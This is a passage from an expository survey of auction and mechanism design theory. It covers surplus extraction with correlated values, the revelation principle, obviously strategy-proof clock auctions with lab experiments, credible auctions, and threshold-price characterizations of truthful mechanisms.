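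0.4 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 + 0.1 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 15.

If bidder 2 wins when both values are 10, the same argument limits revenue to 10 at the profile (10, 20), so expected revenue is again at most 15. If nobody wins at (10, 10), the seller earns nothing there and at most 20 at each of the other profiles, so expected revenue is at most 12. A lottery at (10, 10) gives a weighted average of these bounds, so it can't exceed 15 either.

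The second-price auction falls short of 15 because it gives up the 10 at both mixed profiles. If bidder 1 wins ties, bidder 2 gains nothing by reporting 10 instead of 20 when bidder 1 reports 10, so the seller can charge bidder 2 the full 20.

### How general is the side-payment trick?

Crémer and McLean, whose work is also behind the bet in Chung and Ely's example, discovered that a seller could use correlation in this way. According to *Detectability, Duality, and Surplus Extraction* (2019), their 1985 paper dealt with a monopolist's screening problem and their 1988 paper with private-value auctions. In the 1988 paper, *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, Crémer and McLean identify exactly when an auction can earn the seller as much as she would earn if she knew every bidder's willingness to pay.

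The example works because the two types of bidder have different beliefs. The side payments must satisfy one equation for each value the bidder might have, with one unknown for each report the rival might make. If the values were independent, bidders with values of 10 and 20 would have the same beliefs about the rival and so expect the same side payment. Any side payment that took 2 on average from the bidder with a value of 20 would also take 2 on average from the bidder with a value of 10, who would then stay out. In general, a single schedule of side payments works whenever the beliefs associated with different values are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, with negative weights allowed.

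With less correlation, the choice between DSIC and BIC matters. *Maximizing Revenue with Limited Correlation* (Albert, Conitzer and Lopomo) studies a single bidder whose value is correlated with a signal that both sides observe afterwards. To illustrate the result, suppose the bidder's value is 10, 30 or 40, and the probability of a high signal is 0, 1/2 or 1 respectively. To collect the full value, the seller must always allocate the object. If truthful reporting must also be optimal for every signal, the price can depend only on the signal. Collecting 10 from the lowest type and 40 from the highest requires a price of 10 after a low signal and 40 after a high one, so the middle type pays 25 on average instead of 30.

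Under BIC, the seller can give the middle type a separate contract that charges 15 after a low signal and 45 after a high one, for an average of 30. Neither of the other types would prefer this contract to their own. To keep the middle type from choosing one of the other two contracts, the seller adds large charges to each for signals that its intended bidder never expects.

Interim individual rationality is essential to these results. *Optimal Pricing with Unreliable Signals* (2026) notes that a seller who must satisfy ex post individual rationality generally can't collect the full surplus, even when values are correlated.

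### Objections to charging losers

Crémer and McLean didn't believe their result described real auctions. Arya, Demski and colleagues (2009), in *Quasi-Robust Multiagent Contracts*, quote their comment that intuition and informal evidence suggest the result is "counterfactual". If it held in practice, it would hardly matter that bidders know things the seller doesn't. Amarante (2003), in *Extraction of the Surplus in Standard Auctions*, reports that Crémer once said he would not use such an auction to sell something himself, and that the puzzle was to understand why.

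One common answer is that the payments can be enormous. Let p be the probability that the two bidders in the example have the same value. Solving the two equations again gives

a = 10(1 − p)² / (2p − 1) and b = 10p(1 − p) / (2p − 1).

The charge b for a bidder who values the object at 10 and doesn't get it is 2.67 at p = 0.8, 24.75 at p = 0.55 and about 125 at p = 0.51. Arya and colleagues note that the payments go to infinity as the correlation goes to zero. Crémer thought this didn't adequately explain why sellers use ordinary auctions, because values are often highly correlated and sellers still use them.

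Another problem is how much the seller and the bidders have to know. *Optimal Auctions for Correlated Buyers with Sampling* (2014) lists three assumptions that critics blame for the result: bidders care only about their expected payoff, the seller knows the exact distribution of values, and so do the bidders. As with the bet in Chung and Ely's example, a modest change in beliefs can keep a bidder away. A risk-averse bidder with correct beliefs would also stay away, since the side payments are a gamble that only breaks even on average. In *Mechanism Design for Correlated Valuations*, Albert, Conitzer and colleagues conclude that such mechanisms are "rarely, if ever, implementable" because they require exact knowledge of the distribution.

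Amarante's own explanation is that the seller in an ordinary auction can't learn bidders' beliefs from their bids. Two bidders may value the object equally but have different beliefs about their rivals, perhaps because one has better information. Payments depend only on the bids, and both would bid the same amount. The seller can't tell them apart, so a side payment that leaves one with zero surplus will generally leave the other with a gain or a loss.

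Even if everyone's beliefs are correct, the seller still has to collect the money. Papadimitriou and Pierrakos cite the criticism that charging losers is impractical, especially if bidders can easily cancel after the auction. In the example, suppose bidders accept the 2/3 when they are owed it but refuse to pay the 8/3. The seller then pays out 2/3 on average and collects no side payments, so average revenue falls to 13.33, less than the 14 from a plain second-price auction. The seller could take a deposit before the sale, but then a bidder has to risk that money for an expected gain of zero. Amarante also mentions Robert's result that full extraction fails if bidders are risk-averse or have limited liability, meaning a cap on what they can lose.

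European Union rules let consumers withdraw from many distance sales contracts, such as online purchases. Krähmer and Strausz (2015), in *Optimal Sales Contracts with Withdrawal Rights*, add such a right to a model in which a buyer signs a contract and learns more about the product's value later. The right makes it optimal for the seller to offer a simple contract instead of drawing out the buyer's information in stages. They find that mandatory withdrawal rights have an ambiguous effect on welfare, so EPIR is better justified as a description of what sellers can enforce than as a consumer protection.

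In *On Quitting Rights in Mechanism Design*, Compte and Jehiel point out that most labour contracts let employees leave when they want to, while employers generally have less freedom to replace them. A realistic model of such contracts would apply the ex post condition only to the employee. In *Veto Constraint in Mechanism Design* (2009), they study bargaining over an amount of known size, where each party privately knows what it would get without a deal. If each party can veto the deal at any point and nobody receives a subsidy, some inefficiency is inevitable, whatever the correlation between the parties' outside options.

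### Bidders who refuse to risk a loss

EPIR requires a mechanism to guarantee that honest bidders never get a negative payoff, but it doesn't stop bidders from making risky reports. Some authors instead use "ex post individually rational" to describe a bidder who never takes an action that might lead to a loss. *Optimal Auction Design for Constrained Buyers* (Berzack, Oshman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) distinguishes the two ideas and shows that the second can change which auction is best. In its model, a bidder treats any outcome with a positive chance of a negative payoff as infinitely bad, however high its average payoff.

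Their main example has three bidders whose values are independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The seller wants to maximize consumer surplus, the winner's value minus all payments. A second-price auction yields 0.25 on average, because the highest value averages 0.75 and the second-highest 0.5. With ordinary bidders, the seller does best by giving the object to a random bidder for free, which yields 0.5 on average.

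If bidders refuse to risk a loss, the seller can do better. Let b_(1) be the highest bid and b_(2) the second-highest. The highest bidder always wins. They pay their full bid with probability b_(2)/(10 · b_(1)) and nothing otherwise. Their expected payment is b_(2)/10 whatever they bid, so they have no reason to shade their bid.

Suppose the values are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3. The bidder with a value of 0.5 could win by bidding 0.9. They would pay 0.9 with a probability of about 0.09, so their expected payment would be only 0.08 and their expected payoff 0.42. An ordinary bidder would do this, and honest bidding would break down. A bidder who can't accept any chance of paying 0.9 for something worth 0.5 would not overbid. With such bidders, the object goes to whoever values it most, and average consumer surplus is 0.75 − 0.05 = 0.7.

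The seller could replace the 10 in the formula with 100, which raises average consumer surplus to 0.745. With larger numbers, the surplus gets as close to 0.75 as the seller likes but never reaches it, because nothing deters overbidding without some chance of payment.

This advantage depends on the seller's aim. Berzack and colleagues prove that when bidders' values are independent, a seller who wants to maximize revenue, welfare or a mixture of the two gains nothing from bidders' caution, so Myerson's optimal auction remains optimal. The result also covers other limits on bidders, such as being unable to bid above their value, provided that these limits are no tighter for high-value bidders than for low-value ones and do not impose a fixed budget. The standard proof doesn't carry over, because a mechanism now needs to deter only the lies that bidders are willing to tell. The revelation principle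 also fails in this setting.

Researchers had already assumed cautious bidders for a different purpose. In a second-price auction, suppose a bidder with a value of 10 bids 1,000 and a bidder with a value of 80 bids 0. Neither can gain by changing their bid alone, so this is an equilibrium, and the object goes to the bidder who values it less. Studies of worst-case equilibria often exclude such cases by assuming that nobody bids above their value. Berzack and colleagues trace one justification for this assumption to the idea that bidders avoid any decision that might leave them with a loss. Overbidding was widespread in Kagel and Levin's laboratory auctions, which gives reason to doubt that bidders are this cautious.

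## Why is it enough to study mechanisms that ask bidders for their values?

DSIC and EPIR are conditions on direct mechanisms, but a seller could instead run a clock auction, negotiate with the bidders in turn, or hold several rounds of bidding. The dominant-strategy version of the revelation principle makes it unnecessary to search through all of these. For any mechanism in which every bidder has a dominant strategy at every value, there is a direct mechanism in which truthful reporting is dominant and which produces the same winner and payments at every profile of values.

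The first version came from the study of voting. Gibbard (1973) asked in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* whether any voting system can stop people from misrepresenting their preferences. He proved that if chance plays no role, only trivial rules give every player a dominant strategy whatever their preferences. This result doesn't apply to auctions because bidders' preferences are much more limited. All bidders like money, and in the model used here they differ only in what the object is worth to them.

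Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin (1979) stated and proved the revelation principle for dominant strategies in general form in *The Implementation of Social Choice Rules*. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007) credits five independent efforts with extending Gibbard's idea to Bayesian equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is best on average. One was Myerson's 1977 working paper, *Incentive Compatibility and the Bargaining Problem*, published as an article in 1979.

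### The proof

Take any mechanism, and let g be the rule that turns the bidders' actions into a winner and payments. Let s_i(v_i) be the dominant action of bidder i with value v_i. If the mechanism has several rounds, an action here means a complete plan for all of them. Now define a direct mechanism h, in which the bidders report values r_1, …, r_n and the seller works out the rest:

h(r_1, …, r_n) = g(s_1(r_1), …, s_n(r_n)).

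A mechanism that asks bidders for their values can work as if each bidder had an agent who takes the reported value and plays the dominant strategy for it in the original mechanism. If everyone reports honestly, the agents take the same actions the bidders would have taken, so the outcome is the same.

Truthful reporting is a dominant strategy when an agent collects the bidders' reported values and plays their dominant strategies in the original mechanism for them. Suppose bidder i has a value of 80 and considers reporting 50, while the others report r_-i. The agent would then take the action s_i(50) against the actions s_-i(r_-i). But s_i(80) is dominant for a bidder with a value of 80, so it does at least as well as s_i(50) against any actions, including these. Reporting 80 is therefore at least as good as reporting 50. The same argument works for every value, every lie and every list of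 rival reports.

In symbols, let u_i(outcome, v_i) be bidder i's payoff. Dominance in the original mechanism means that for every action a_i and every list a_-i of the others' actions,

u_i(g(s_i(v_i), a_-i), v_i) ≥ u_i(g(a_i, a_-i), v_i).

Setting a_i = s_i(r) and a_-i = s_-i(v_-i) in the original mechanism's dominant-strategy inequalities gives the DSIC inequality for the direct mechanism. The proof uses only the inequalities for actions that a bidder would take at some value.

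### From a clock to sealed bids

Suppose a clock auction starts at a reserve price of 50, and bidders 1, 2 and 3 have values of 80, 65 and 40. Staying in until the price reaches their value is a dominant strategy for each bidder. Bidder 3 never joins, bidder 2 quits at 65, and bidder 1 wins and pays 65.

In the direct version, each bidder gives the seller a number, and the seller simulates the clock, with each bidder quitting at their number. The simulated clock stops at the second-highest number, or at 50 if only one bidder joins. The bidder with the highest number wins at that price. This is the second-price auction with a reserve of 50, so the seller can find the winner and price from the numbers without running the clock.

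If bidder 2 falsely reports 90, the simulated price rises to 80, where bidder 1 drops out, and bidder 2 pays 80 for an object worth 65. Bidder 2 could have made the same mistake in the auction room by staying in too long. In the room, bidders can also follow plans that no report can reproduce, such as quitting as soon as one rival does. The direct mechanism excludes these plans, but this does not hurt the bidders, because none of the plans does better than staying in until the price reaches one's value.

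### Chance, and the right to stay out

If g is deterministic and each s_i assigns a single action to each value, the direct mechanism h is also deterministic, because the reports determine the actions, and the actions determine the winner and payments.

The direct mechanism is also EPIR if each bidder in the original mechanism has an action, such as staying out, that gives a payoff of zero whatever the others do. A dominant strategy always does at least as well as this action, so its payoff is never negative, and an honest bidder gets the same payoff in the direct mechanism. An auction with a mandatory fee offers no such action. If the fee is optional, bidders have no dominant strategy, so this version of the principle doesn't apply.

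The revelation principle is especially useful for proving impossibility results. In the earlier example with values of 10 and 20, no DSIC and EPIR mechanism could earn more than 15 on average. By the revelation principle, the same limit applies to every clock auction, series of offers or negotiation in which bidders have dominant strategies and may stay out, so there is no need to examine each one separately.

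Studying direct mechanisms, which ask bidders for their values, also helps researchers find good mechanisms. The Royal Swedish Academy explains that they are not meant to describe real institutions, but finding the best direct mechanism is a well-defined mathematical problem. Once researchers have solved it, they can look for a more realistic mechanism that produces the same outcomes.

### What the principle doesn't promise

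The first-price auction needs the Bayesian version of the revelation principle, not the dominant-strategy version, because a bidder's best bid depends on what the rivals bid. The proof is the same, with "best whatever the others do" replaced by "best on average, given the others' equilibrium strategies". The resulting mechanism is BIC but may not be DSIC, as with the half-price rule. Likewise, a right to stay out guarantees only interim individual rationality.

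The direct mechanism may also have equilibria in which bidders lie. In a second-price auction, for example, it is an equilibrium for a bidder with a value of 10 to bid 1,000 and a bidder with a value of 80 to bid 0. Bidding 80 dominates bidding 0, but against a bid of 1,000 both give the bidder with a value of 80 a payoff of zero.

The clock auction has the same equilibrium, in which the first bidder plans to stay in until 1,000 and the second quits at once. In other cases, converting to a direct mechanism creates the problem. In an example with eight abstract outcomes from Dasgupta and colleagues, the direct mechanism has dominant strategies that the original lacked, and these lead to an outcome the designer did not want.

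A sale can have the same problem. Suppose bidder 1 buys the object at 50 if they report more than 50. Otherwise, the seller offers it to bidder 2 at a price equal to bidder 1's report. Reporting honestly is a dominant strategy for both bidders. But if bidder 1's value is 30, every report from 0 to 50 is dominant and gives them a payoff of zero. If bidder 2's value is 40, they buy the object for 30 when bidder 1 reports honestly, get it for free when bidder 1 reports 0, and don't buy it when bidder 1 reports 50.

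Now suppose bidder 2 can name a price instead of reporting a value, and bidder 1 must then buy at that price if bidder 1's report is higher. Bidder 2 gains nothing by naming a price, and any bidder 2 with a positive value does better to report that value. But lying can now hurt bidder 1. Someone with a value of 30 who reports 50 might have to buy at 40, and someone with the same value who reports 10 might miss a chance to buy at 20. Reporting truthfully is therefore bidder 1's only dominant strategy. The direct mechanism given by the revelation principle omits the option to name a price, because no bidder 2 uses it in a dominant strategy. Without that option, some lies are again dominant strategies for bidder 1.

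Dasgupta and colleagues offer two reasons not to worry that bidders may have dominant strategies other than telling the truth. The first is that people will probably tell the truth if nothing else is better. The second is that if nobody is ever indifferent between two outcomes, a player's dominant strategies must all produce the same outcome, since otherwise the player would do better with one of them. The second reason doesn't apply to selling an object, because a losing bidder who pays nothing is indifferent about who else gets the object and at what price.

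Implementation theory, a separate branch of the field, studies how to design mechanisms in which every equilibrium is satisfactory. Garg and colleagues credit Eric Maskin with the first general solution. Direct mechanisms are not always enough here, because ruling out the bad equilibria may require an option that nobody uses.

### Are clocks easier to understand?

The clock auction and the second-price auction should produce the same results if everyone plays their dominant strategy. In the laboratory, people do so far more often with the clock. Shengwu Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, proposes an explanation. (He is not the Li who extended Chung and Ely's result.)

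Li's stricter condition, obvious dominance, compares a strategy with every alternative from the first point at which the two would act differently. From that point on, the strategy's worst possible outcome must be at least as good as the alternative's best possible outcome.

Suppose a bidder in a clock auction values the object at $10 and the price is $7. Quitting gives a payoff of zero, while staying in with a plan to quit at $10 gives at least zero. Once the price has passed $10, staying in can't give more than zero, so quitting is at least as good. The bidder can therefore decide without thinking about what the others might do.

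In a sealed-bid second-price auction, the same bidder might compare bids of $10 and $11. Honesty is dominant, but it is not obviously dominant, because the worst result of bidding $10 is to lose and get nothing, while the best result of bidding $11 is to win at a very low price. To see that $10 is the better bid, the bidder must notice that whenever $11 wins at a price below $10, a bid of $10 wins at that price too. Li proves that people who know which outcomes each strategy can lead to, but can't match them up case by case, can recognize a strategy as dominant only if it is obviously dominant.

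Converting a mechanism to a direct one can therefore remove a property that matters to bidders. Li also shows that in a single-object auction, every mechanism with obviously dominant strategies is essentially a "personal-clock auction". In the usual form, each bidder faces a price that can only rise and decides whether to continue or quit. The prices may differ between bidders, and one bidder's price may depend on what the others have done.

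Li tested the idea at Ohio State University in 2015 with 144 subjects in 36 groups of four. Half the groups played ten rounds of a clock auction, and half played ten rounds of a sealed-bid second-price auction. In each round, a subject's value was the sum of an amount between $10 and $110 that the whole group shared and a private amount between $0 and $20. Subjects knew only the total. The instructions didn't mention dominant strategies.

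Each group then played ten rounds of an unfamiliar variant, in which the highest bidder won only by beating the second-highest bid by a random markup of up to $3, and then paid that bid plus the markup. This tested whether the clock's advantage came only from familiarity. The table gives the average gap, in dollars, between the second-highest bid and the second-highest value. If everyone played the dominant strategy, the gap would be zero.

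| Auction | Rounds | Sealed bids | Clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1–5 | 8.04 | 3.19 |
| Standard | 6–10 | 4.99 | 1.77 |
| With markup | 1–5 | 3.99 | 1.83 |
| With markup | 6–10 | 3.69 | 1.29 |

The errors with sealed bids were large. If everyone had played the dominant strategy, the winner's profit in the standard auctions would have averaged about $4. In the standard format, the closing price was within $2 of its theoretical level 31 percentage points more often with the clock than with sealed bids.

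A later experiment in Berlin reproduced these results almost exactly but cast doubt on Li's explanation. It used Li's instructions in translation, the same draws of values, and 66 to 72 participants for each format. In a clock auction, unlike a sealed-bid auction, bidders watch a price rise, act while it is rising, and see how many rivals remain. Of these differences, only acting while the price rises makes the dominant strategy obvious. The experiment included three more formats to separate the effects. In two of them, one with a count of the remaining bidders and one without, bidders submitted sealed bids and then watched a clock play out the result. In the third, they bid on a live clock without the count.

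After the first three rounds, watching the clock play out sealed bids accounted for about half of the difference between the standard formats. The live count accounted for almost 40%. Acting on the clock accounted for only 12%, which was not statistically significant.

The first-round results fit Li's theory better. Live-clock bids missed the bidders' values by 6 to 10 euros on average, compared with 12 to 15 euros for sealed bids. But the advantage faded quickly. By the second round, bidders who had watched a single replay did better than live-clock bidders had in their first round. In the unfamiliar markup auctions, the live clock had no advantage even at the start.

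Bidders learned to overbid systematically only in the sealed-bid second-price auction without a replay. Eventually, about 40% of its bids exceeded the bidder's value by more than one euro, compared with fewer than 20% in each of the other formats. These results suggest that much of the confusion about the sealed-bid format comes from how sellers present it. A seller who prefers sealed bids, perhaps because the bidders are in different time zones, could keep them and replay the result on a clock.

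### Sellers who invent bids

In a direct mechanism, the seller also learns every bidder's value before setting a price. *Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) studies what a seller might do with this information when talking to each bidder privately. A deviation from the rules is safe if what each bidder sees could always have happened with the seller following the rules. Inventing a second-highest bid is safe, because the winner can't rule out that somebody made it. A mechanism is credible if no safe deviation is more profitable for the seller than following the rules.

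Sellers sometimes manipulate prices in practice. Akbarpour and Li quote a Connecticut auctioneer who ran second-price auctions by mail and admitted to charging a trusting elderly customer his full bid on every lot. Christie's and Sotheby's may legally call out fictitious bids. Some online advertising exchanges have raised the minimum price after the bids came in.

Akbarpour and Li look for credible versions of the revenue-maximizing auction, assuming that bidders have independent values from the same regular distribution and that only the winner pays. The first-price auction with a reserve is the only credible one in which each bidder acts just once, without learning anything about the others' actions. The winner pays their own bid, so the seller can't raise the price by inventing a rival bid. But bidders don't have dominant strategies in it. Under some technical conditions, the only credible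 version with dominant strategies is the ascending auction with a suitable reserve. A seller can therefore have any two of a single round, dominant strategies and credibility, but not all three.

The ascending auction is credible because the seller doesn't know how high the last bidder would go. Suppose values are independent and uniformly distributed from 0 to 100, the reserve is 50, and the second-last bidder quits at 65. The seller could sell at 65, or pretend that somebody is still bidding and raise the price to 70. The remaining bidder's value is equally likely to be anything from 65 to 100, so they would pay 70 with probability 30/35. Raising the price would therefore bring in 70 × 30/35 = 60 on average, which is less than 65. Any other price above 65 also does worse. If the auction started below 50, the same trick would raise the seller's expected revenue whenever the second-last bidder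 quit below 50, so the auction's credibility depends on the reserve.

Direct mechanisms are not enough when the seller may not follow the rules. If bidders have dominant strategies in a competitive sale, the price each one faces depends on the others' values, and a seller who has seen all the reports can misstate it. Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang (2025), in *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions*, find that if the seller's own cost is private, even the optimal first-price auction is not credible, while an ascending auction can still be.

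### When the principle fails

The proof assumes that the seller uses the reports only to apply the rule h, which may be false if the seller can make new offers later. Suppose a seller posts a price of 50 to a single buyer whose value is 30. The buyer declines, and the seller learns only that the value is below 50. In the direct version, the buyer reports 30. If the seller can return the next day with a new offer, the price will be 30, and the buyer gains nothing. By reporting 10, the buyer would get a price of 10 and a payoff of 20, so reporting truthfully is no longer the best strategy.

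*Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment* (Doval and Skreta, 2021) restores the revelation principle for sellers who can commit only to the current period's rules. The buyer reports privately to the mechanism, and the seller doesn't see the report. The mechanism then announces an outcome and a belief that the seller should hold about the buyer, for example that the value is somewhere below 50. With these mechanisms, it is again enough to consider truthful reports, but the designer must also ensure that the seller's later offers are the best ones for the seller, given the announced beliefs.

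The proof also assumes that bidders are free to take any action and make any report. It rules out a lie because the corresponding deviation in the original mechanism would not benefit the bidder. If the bidder could not or would not have made that deviation, for instance because it risked a loss, this argument does not rule out the lie. The principle fails for this reason when bidders are cautious in the sense of Berzack and colleagues.

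Finally, the principle can fail when bidders' choices depend on which other options are available, as Barlo and Dalkıran (2026) show by example in *Ex-post Behavioral Implementation*. Suppose a seller offers an object for 50, or the same object in a fancier box for 90. Nobody buys the fancier box, but some buyers accept the price of 50 only because it looks cheap next to 90. The direct mechanism leaves out the offer that nobody takes, so those buyers no longer buy the object.

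## Which deterministic mechanisms satisfy both conditions?

A deterministic mechanism in which losers pay nothing is DSIC and EPIR exactly when each bidder faces a price that depends only on the others' reports, wins at that price if their own report is above it, and loses if their report is below it. Nisan proves a version of this result without calculus in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*.

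### Two prices for each bidder

Choose one bidder and hold the others' reports fixed. The bidder's report can now lead to only two results, winning or losing.

For any given list v_-i of the others' reports, bidder i must pay the same amount w for every winning report. If a report of 70 won at a price of 40 and a report of 90 won at a price of 55, a bidder with a value of 90 would report 70, get the same object and save 15, so the mechanism would not be DSIC. For the same reason, bidder i must pay the same amount l for every losing report. Bidder i's report therefore affects the payment only by determining whether bidder i wins or loses.

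A bidder with value v_i gets v_i − w from winning and −l from losing, so winning is better if v_i is above w − l and worse if it is below. Under DSIC, a truthful report must produce the better result, so bidder i wins if v_i is above the threshold price t = w − l and loses if it is below. The allocation rule is therefore monotone, meaning that a winner who raises their report still wins if the others' reports stay the same.

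EPIR adds only the restriction that l can't be positive, because a loser's payoff is −l. The winner then pays w = t + l, which is at most t and therefore at most the winner's value. The mandatory fee and Kushnir's side payments discussed earlier can violate EPIR by making l positive. They change w and l by the same amount, so t and who wins stay the same.

EPIR allows the seller to pay losers. Lowering both w and l by 5 gives the bidder 5 more at every report and changes nothing else. A seller who wants revenue will set l to zero. Papadimitriou and Pierrakos require that no payment be negative, which under EPIR also makes l zero. The winner then pays exactly t.

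Conversely, any monotone allocation rule satisfies both conditions if each winner pays their threshold price and losers pay nothing. Each bidder then faces a price they can't influence, so truthful reporting is optimal for the same reason as in a second-price auction. It never leads to a loss, because a truthful bidder wins only if their value is at least their threshold price.

The third-price auction has a monotone allocation rule, but it is not dominant-strategy incentive compatible because the winner can pay less than the threshold. Against rival bids of 8 and 6, the threshold is 8 but the winner pays 6.

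### How much monotonicity rules out

Suppose two bidders can each have a high or a low value. At each of the four value profiles, the seller can sell to bidder 1, sell to bidder 2 or keep the object, so there are 81 deterministic allocation rules. Of these, 30 are monotone for both bidders. With three possible values each, there are 19,683 rules. Liu and colleagues checked all of them by computer for one example, looking for a deterministic BIC mechanism that no deterministic DSIC mechanism can match.

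In their example, each bidder's value is 100 with probability 0.8, 10 with probability 0.15 and 1 with probability 0.05. Under one of the rules they found, bidder 2 wins whenever their value is 100. Otherwise, bidder 1 wins if their value is 100 or if the two values are equal, and the seller keeps the object in the remaining cases. Bidder 1's chance of winning is 5% with a value of 1, 15% with a value of 10 and 20% with a value of 100. A higher value never lowers either bidder's average chance of winning, so suitable payments make the rule BIC.

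However, no payments can make it DSIC, because when bidder 2 reports 1, bidder 1 wins by reporting 1 but loses by reporting 10. The rule yields average revenue of 85 and average welfare of about 96.23. Only four deterministic BIC rules achieve this pair, and none of them is DSIC. Among deterministic rules, requiring DSIC can therefore rule out combinations of revenue and welfare that BIC rules achieve, even when values are independent.

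### Ties, certain winners and gaps between values

A bidder whose value equals the threshold is indifferent between winning and losing, so the tie-breaking rule can choose either outcome. In a second-price auction where ties go to the lower-numbered bidder, bidder 1 beats a rival report of 65 by reporting 65, but bidder 2 has to report more than 65. Bidder 2 then has no lowest winning report, and the threshold is the infimum of the winning reports, which is 65.

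Some bidders can't win at all, given the others' reports. Their threshold is effectively infinite, and they pay nothing. Others win whatever they report, so DSIC requires only that their price not depend on their own report. EPIR then requires this price to be no higher than the bidder's lowest possible value. If that value is 0, the bidder gets the object for free, but if it is 20, the seller can charge 20.

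When a bidder has finitely many possible values, more than one price can satisfy both conditions. Suppose a bidder's value is either 10 or 20 and the bidder wins only by reporting 20. The price must be at least 10, or a bidder with a value of 10 would report 20. It must be at most 20, or a truthful winner would lose money. Any price from 10 to 20 satisfies both conditions, and a seller who wants revenue will charge 20. Bidder 2 paid this price in the earlier example where the best rule under EPIR earned 15. *Efficiency-Revenue Trade-offs in Auctions* (Diakonikolas, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2012) likewise sets the price at the lowest of the winner's possible values that would still win. The choice of price matters less when the possible values are close together. If values are whole numbers and a bidder has to beat a report of 65, any price from 65 to 66 works.

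### Prices set by the others' reports

Every deterministic mechanism that satisfies both conditions is equivalent to making each bidder a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The seller collects the reports, calculates each bidder's price from the others' reports, and sells to the bidder who would accept. *Improved Approximations for Posted Price Mechanisms, Second Price Auctions and Free-Order Prophets* (Beyhaghi, Golrezaei and colleagues, 2018) calls this the taxation principle and credits it to Hammond (1979).

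The seller has to coordinate the prices because at most one bidder can buy. If the seller offers the object to two bidders at 50 each and their values are 80 and 65, both accept. One solution is to approach bidder 1 first and make an offer to bidder 2 only if bidder 1 declines. In a second-price auction, each bidder's price is the larger of the highest rival report and the reserve, so two bidders accept only if they tie.

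Papadimitriou and Pierrakos describe the case of two bidders geometrically, with bidder 1's value on the horizontal axis and bidder 2's on the vertical axis. If bidder 1 wins at some point, they also win at every point directly to its right, and if bidder 2 wins at some point, they also win at every point directly above it. The two winning regions can't overlap, but their boundaries can otherwise have any shape.

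A higher report from one bidder can lower the other's price. Suppose the seller offers the object only to bidder 1, at a price of 60 if bidder 2 reports less than 50 and 40 otherwise. This mechanism satisfies both conditions, and it makes sense if a high value for bidder 2 suggests a low value for bidder 1.

Beyhaghi and colleagues study how much revenue a seller loses by fixing every price before seeing any reports, when values are independent. One of their schemes uses the pricing rule from the revenue-maximizing auction, but calculates each bidder's price from randomly drawn rival values instead of the rivals' actual reports. Suppose n bidders have almost identical values, all slightly above 1. The revenue-maximizing auction always sells. Under the scheme, each bidder has a 1/n chance of accepting their price, so everyone refuses with probability (1 − 1/n)^n, which is 25% with two bidders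 and about 37% with many. A single price of 1 for everyone would earn much more because it always sells. Across all cases, the better of the two approaches, random prices or one well-chosen price for everyone, earns at least 65.43% of the best possible revenue.

### Selling to the highest score

One way to set prices so that at most one bidder wins is to give each bidder a score that rises with their report and sell to the bidder with the highest score, provided it isn't negative. A bidder's threshold is then the report at which their score equals the highest rival score or zero, whichever is larger.

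Suppose bidder 1's score is 2v_1 − 100 and bidder 2's is 2v_2 − 200, with ties going to bidder 1. These scores maximize average revenue if the values are independent, with v_1 uniform between 0 and 100 and v_2 uniform between 0 and 200. Bidder 1 wins if

2v_1 − 100 ≥ 0 and 2v_1 − 100 ≥ 2v_2 − 200,

which means that v_1 is at least 50 and at least v_2 − 50. The same calculation for bidder 2 gives the second threshold:

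t_1(v_2) = max(50, v_2 − 50)

t_2(v_1) = max(100, v_1 + 50).

| v_1 | v_2 | Score of bidder 1 | Score of bidder 2 | Price for bidder 1 | Price for bidder 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 90 | 20 | −20 | 50 | 110 | Bidder 1 pays 50 |
| 80 | 120 | 60 | 40 | 70 | 130 | Bidder 1 pays 70 |
| 80 | 140 | 60 | 80 | 90 | 130 | Bidder 2 pays 130 |
| 30 | 110 | −40 | 20 | 60 | 100 | Bidder 2 pays 100 |
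| 40 | 90 | −20 | −20 | 50 | 100 | No sale |

In the second row, the bidder with the lower value wins. Bidder 2 values the object at 120 but would have to pay 130 to win, so they have no reason to overstate their value. In the last row, both bidders would pay something for the object, but neither meets their minimum price.

### The general payment formula

Textbooks usually state the result in a form that also covers lotteries, often under the name "Myerson's lemma". Here x_i is the probability that bidder i wins and p_i is the average payment. If values can be any number from zero upward, a mechanism is DSIC exactly when x_i never falls as bidder i's report rises and

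p_i(v_i, v_-i) = v_i · x_i(v_i, v_-i) − ∫₀^{v_i} x_i(z, v_-i) dz + c_i(v_-i).

The last term is a bidder's payment when they report zero, and it can depend on the others' reports. EPIR requires it to be at most zero. I will drop it from the examples.

For a deterministic mechanism, the integral is the winner's value minus the threshold. If bidder 1 reports 80 and the threshold is 70, the payment is 80 − 10 = 70. With a lottery, the expected payment is the sum of each increase in the chance of winning times the report at which it occurs. Suppose reports below 20 lose, reports from 20 to 60 win half the time, and higher reports always win. A bidder who reports 80 pays 80 − (20 + 20) = 40 on average, which is ½ × 20 = 10 for the first half of the chance of winning plus ½ × 60 = 30 for the second.

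Apt and Heering found that several well-known proofs of this formula's uniqueness were incomplete. In a 2001 article, Aaron Archer and Éva Tardos derived the formula for smooth allocation rules and claimed it for all monotone ones. In the proof for lotteries, Nisan shows that the payment rises at the rate z · x′(z), where x′ is the slope of the allocation rule, and then integrates by parts. Nisan acknowledges that the slope may not exist everywhere, but argues that it exists almost everywhere and that this is enough.

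Calculating payments by adding up z · x′(z) doesn't work for a rule with a jump. Suppose a bidder wins with any report above ½. The slope is zero everywhere except at ½, where it doesn't exist, so the calculation gives a payment of zero instead of the correct ½. Every deterministic rule in which a bidder can both win and lose has such a jump, so a proof that uses this calculation fails for the simplest auctions, although Nisan's separate proof for deterministic mechanisms is sound. The calculation can also fail for continuous rules. The Cantor function rises from 0 to 1 without a jump, yet its slope is zero almost everywhere. The textbook proofs by Vijay Krishna and Tilman Börgers are correct, but they rely on a more advanced theory of integration.

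Apt and Heering repaired the argument by comparing two payment rules that both make the same allocation rule DSIC. Take two reports a < b, and let Δ be the increase in the chance of winning between them. A bidder with value a must not gain by reporting b, and a bidder with value b must not gain by reporting a, so

a · Δ ≤ p(b) − p(a) ≤ b · Δ.

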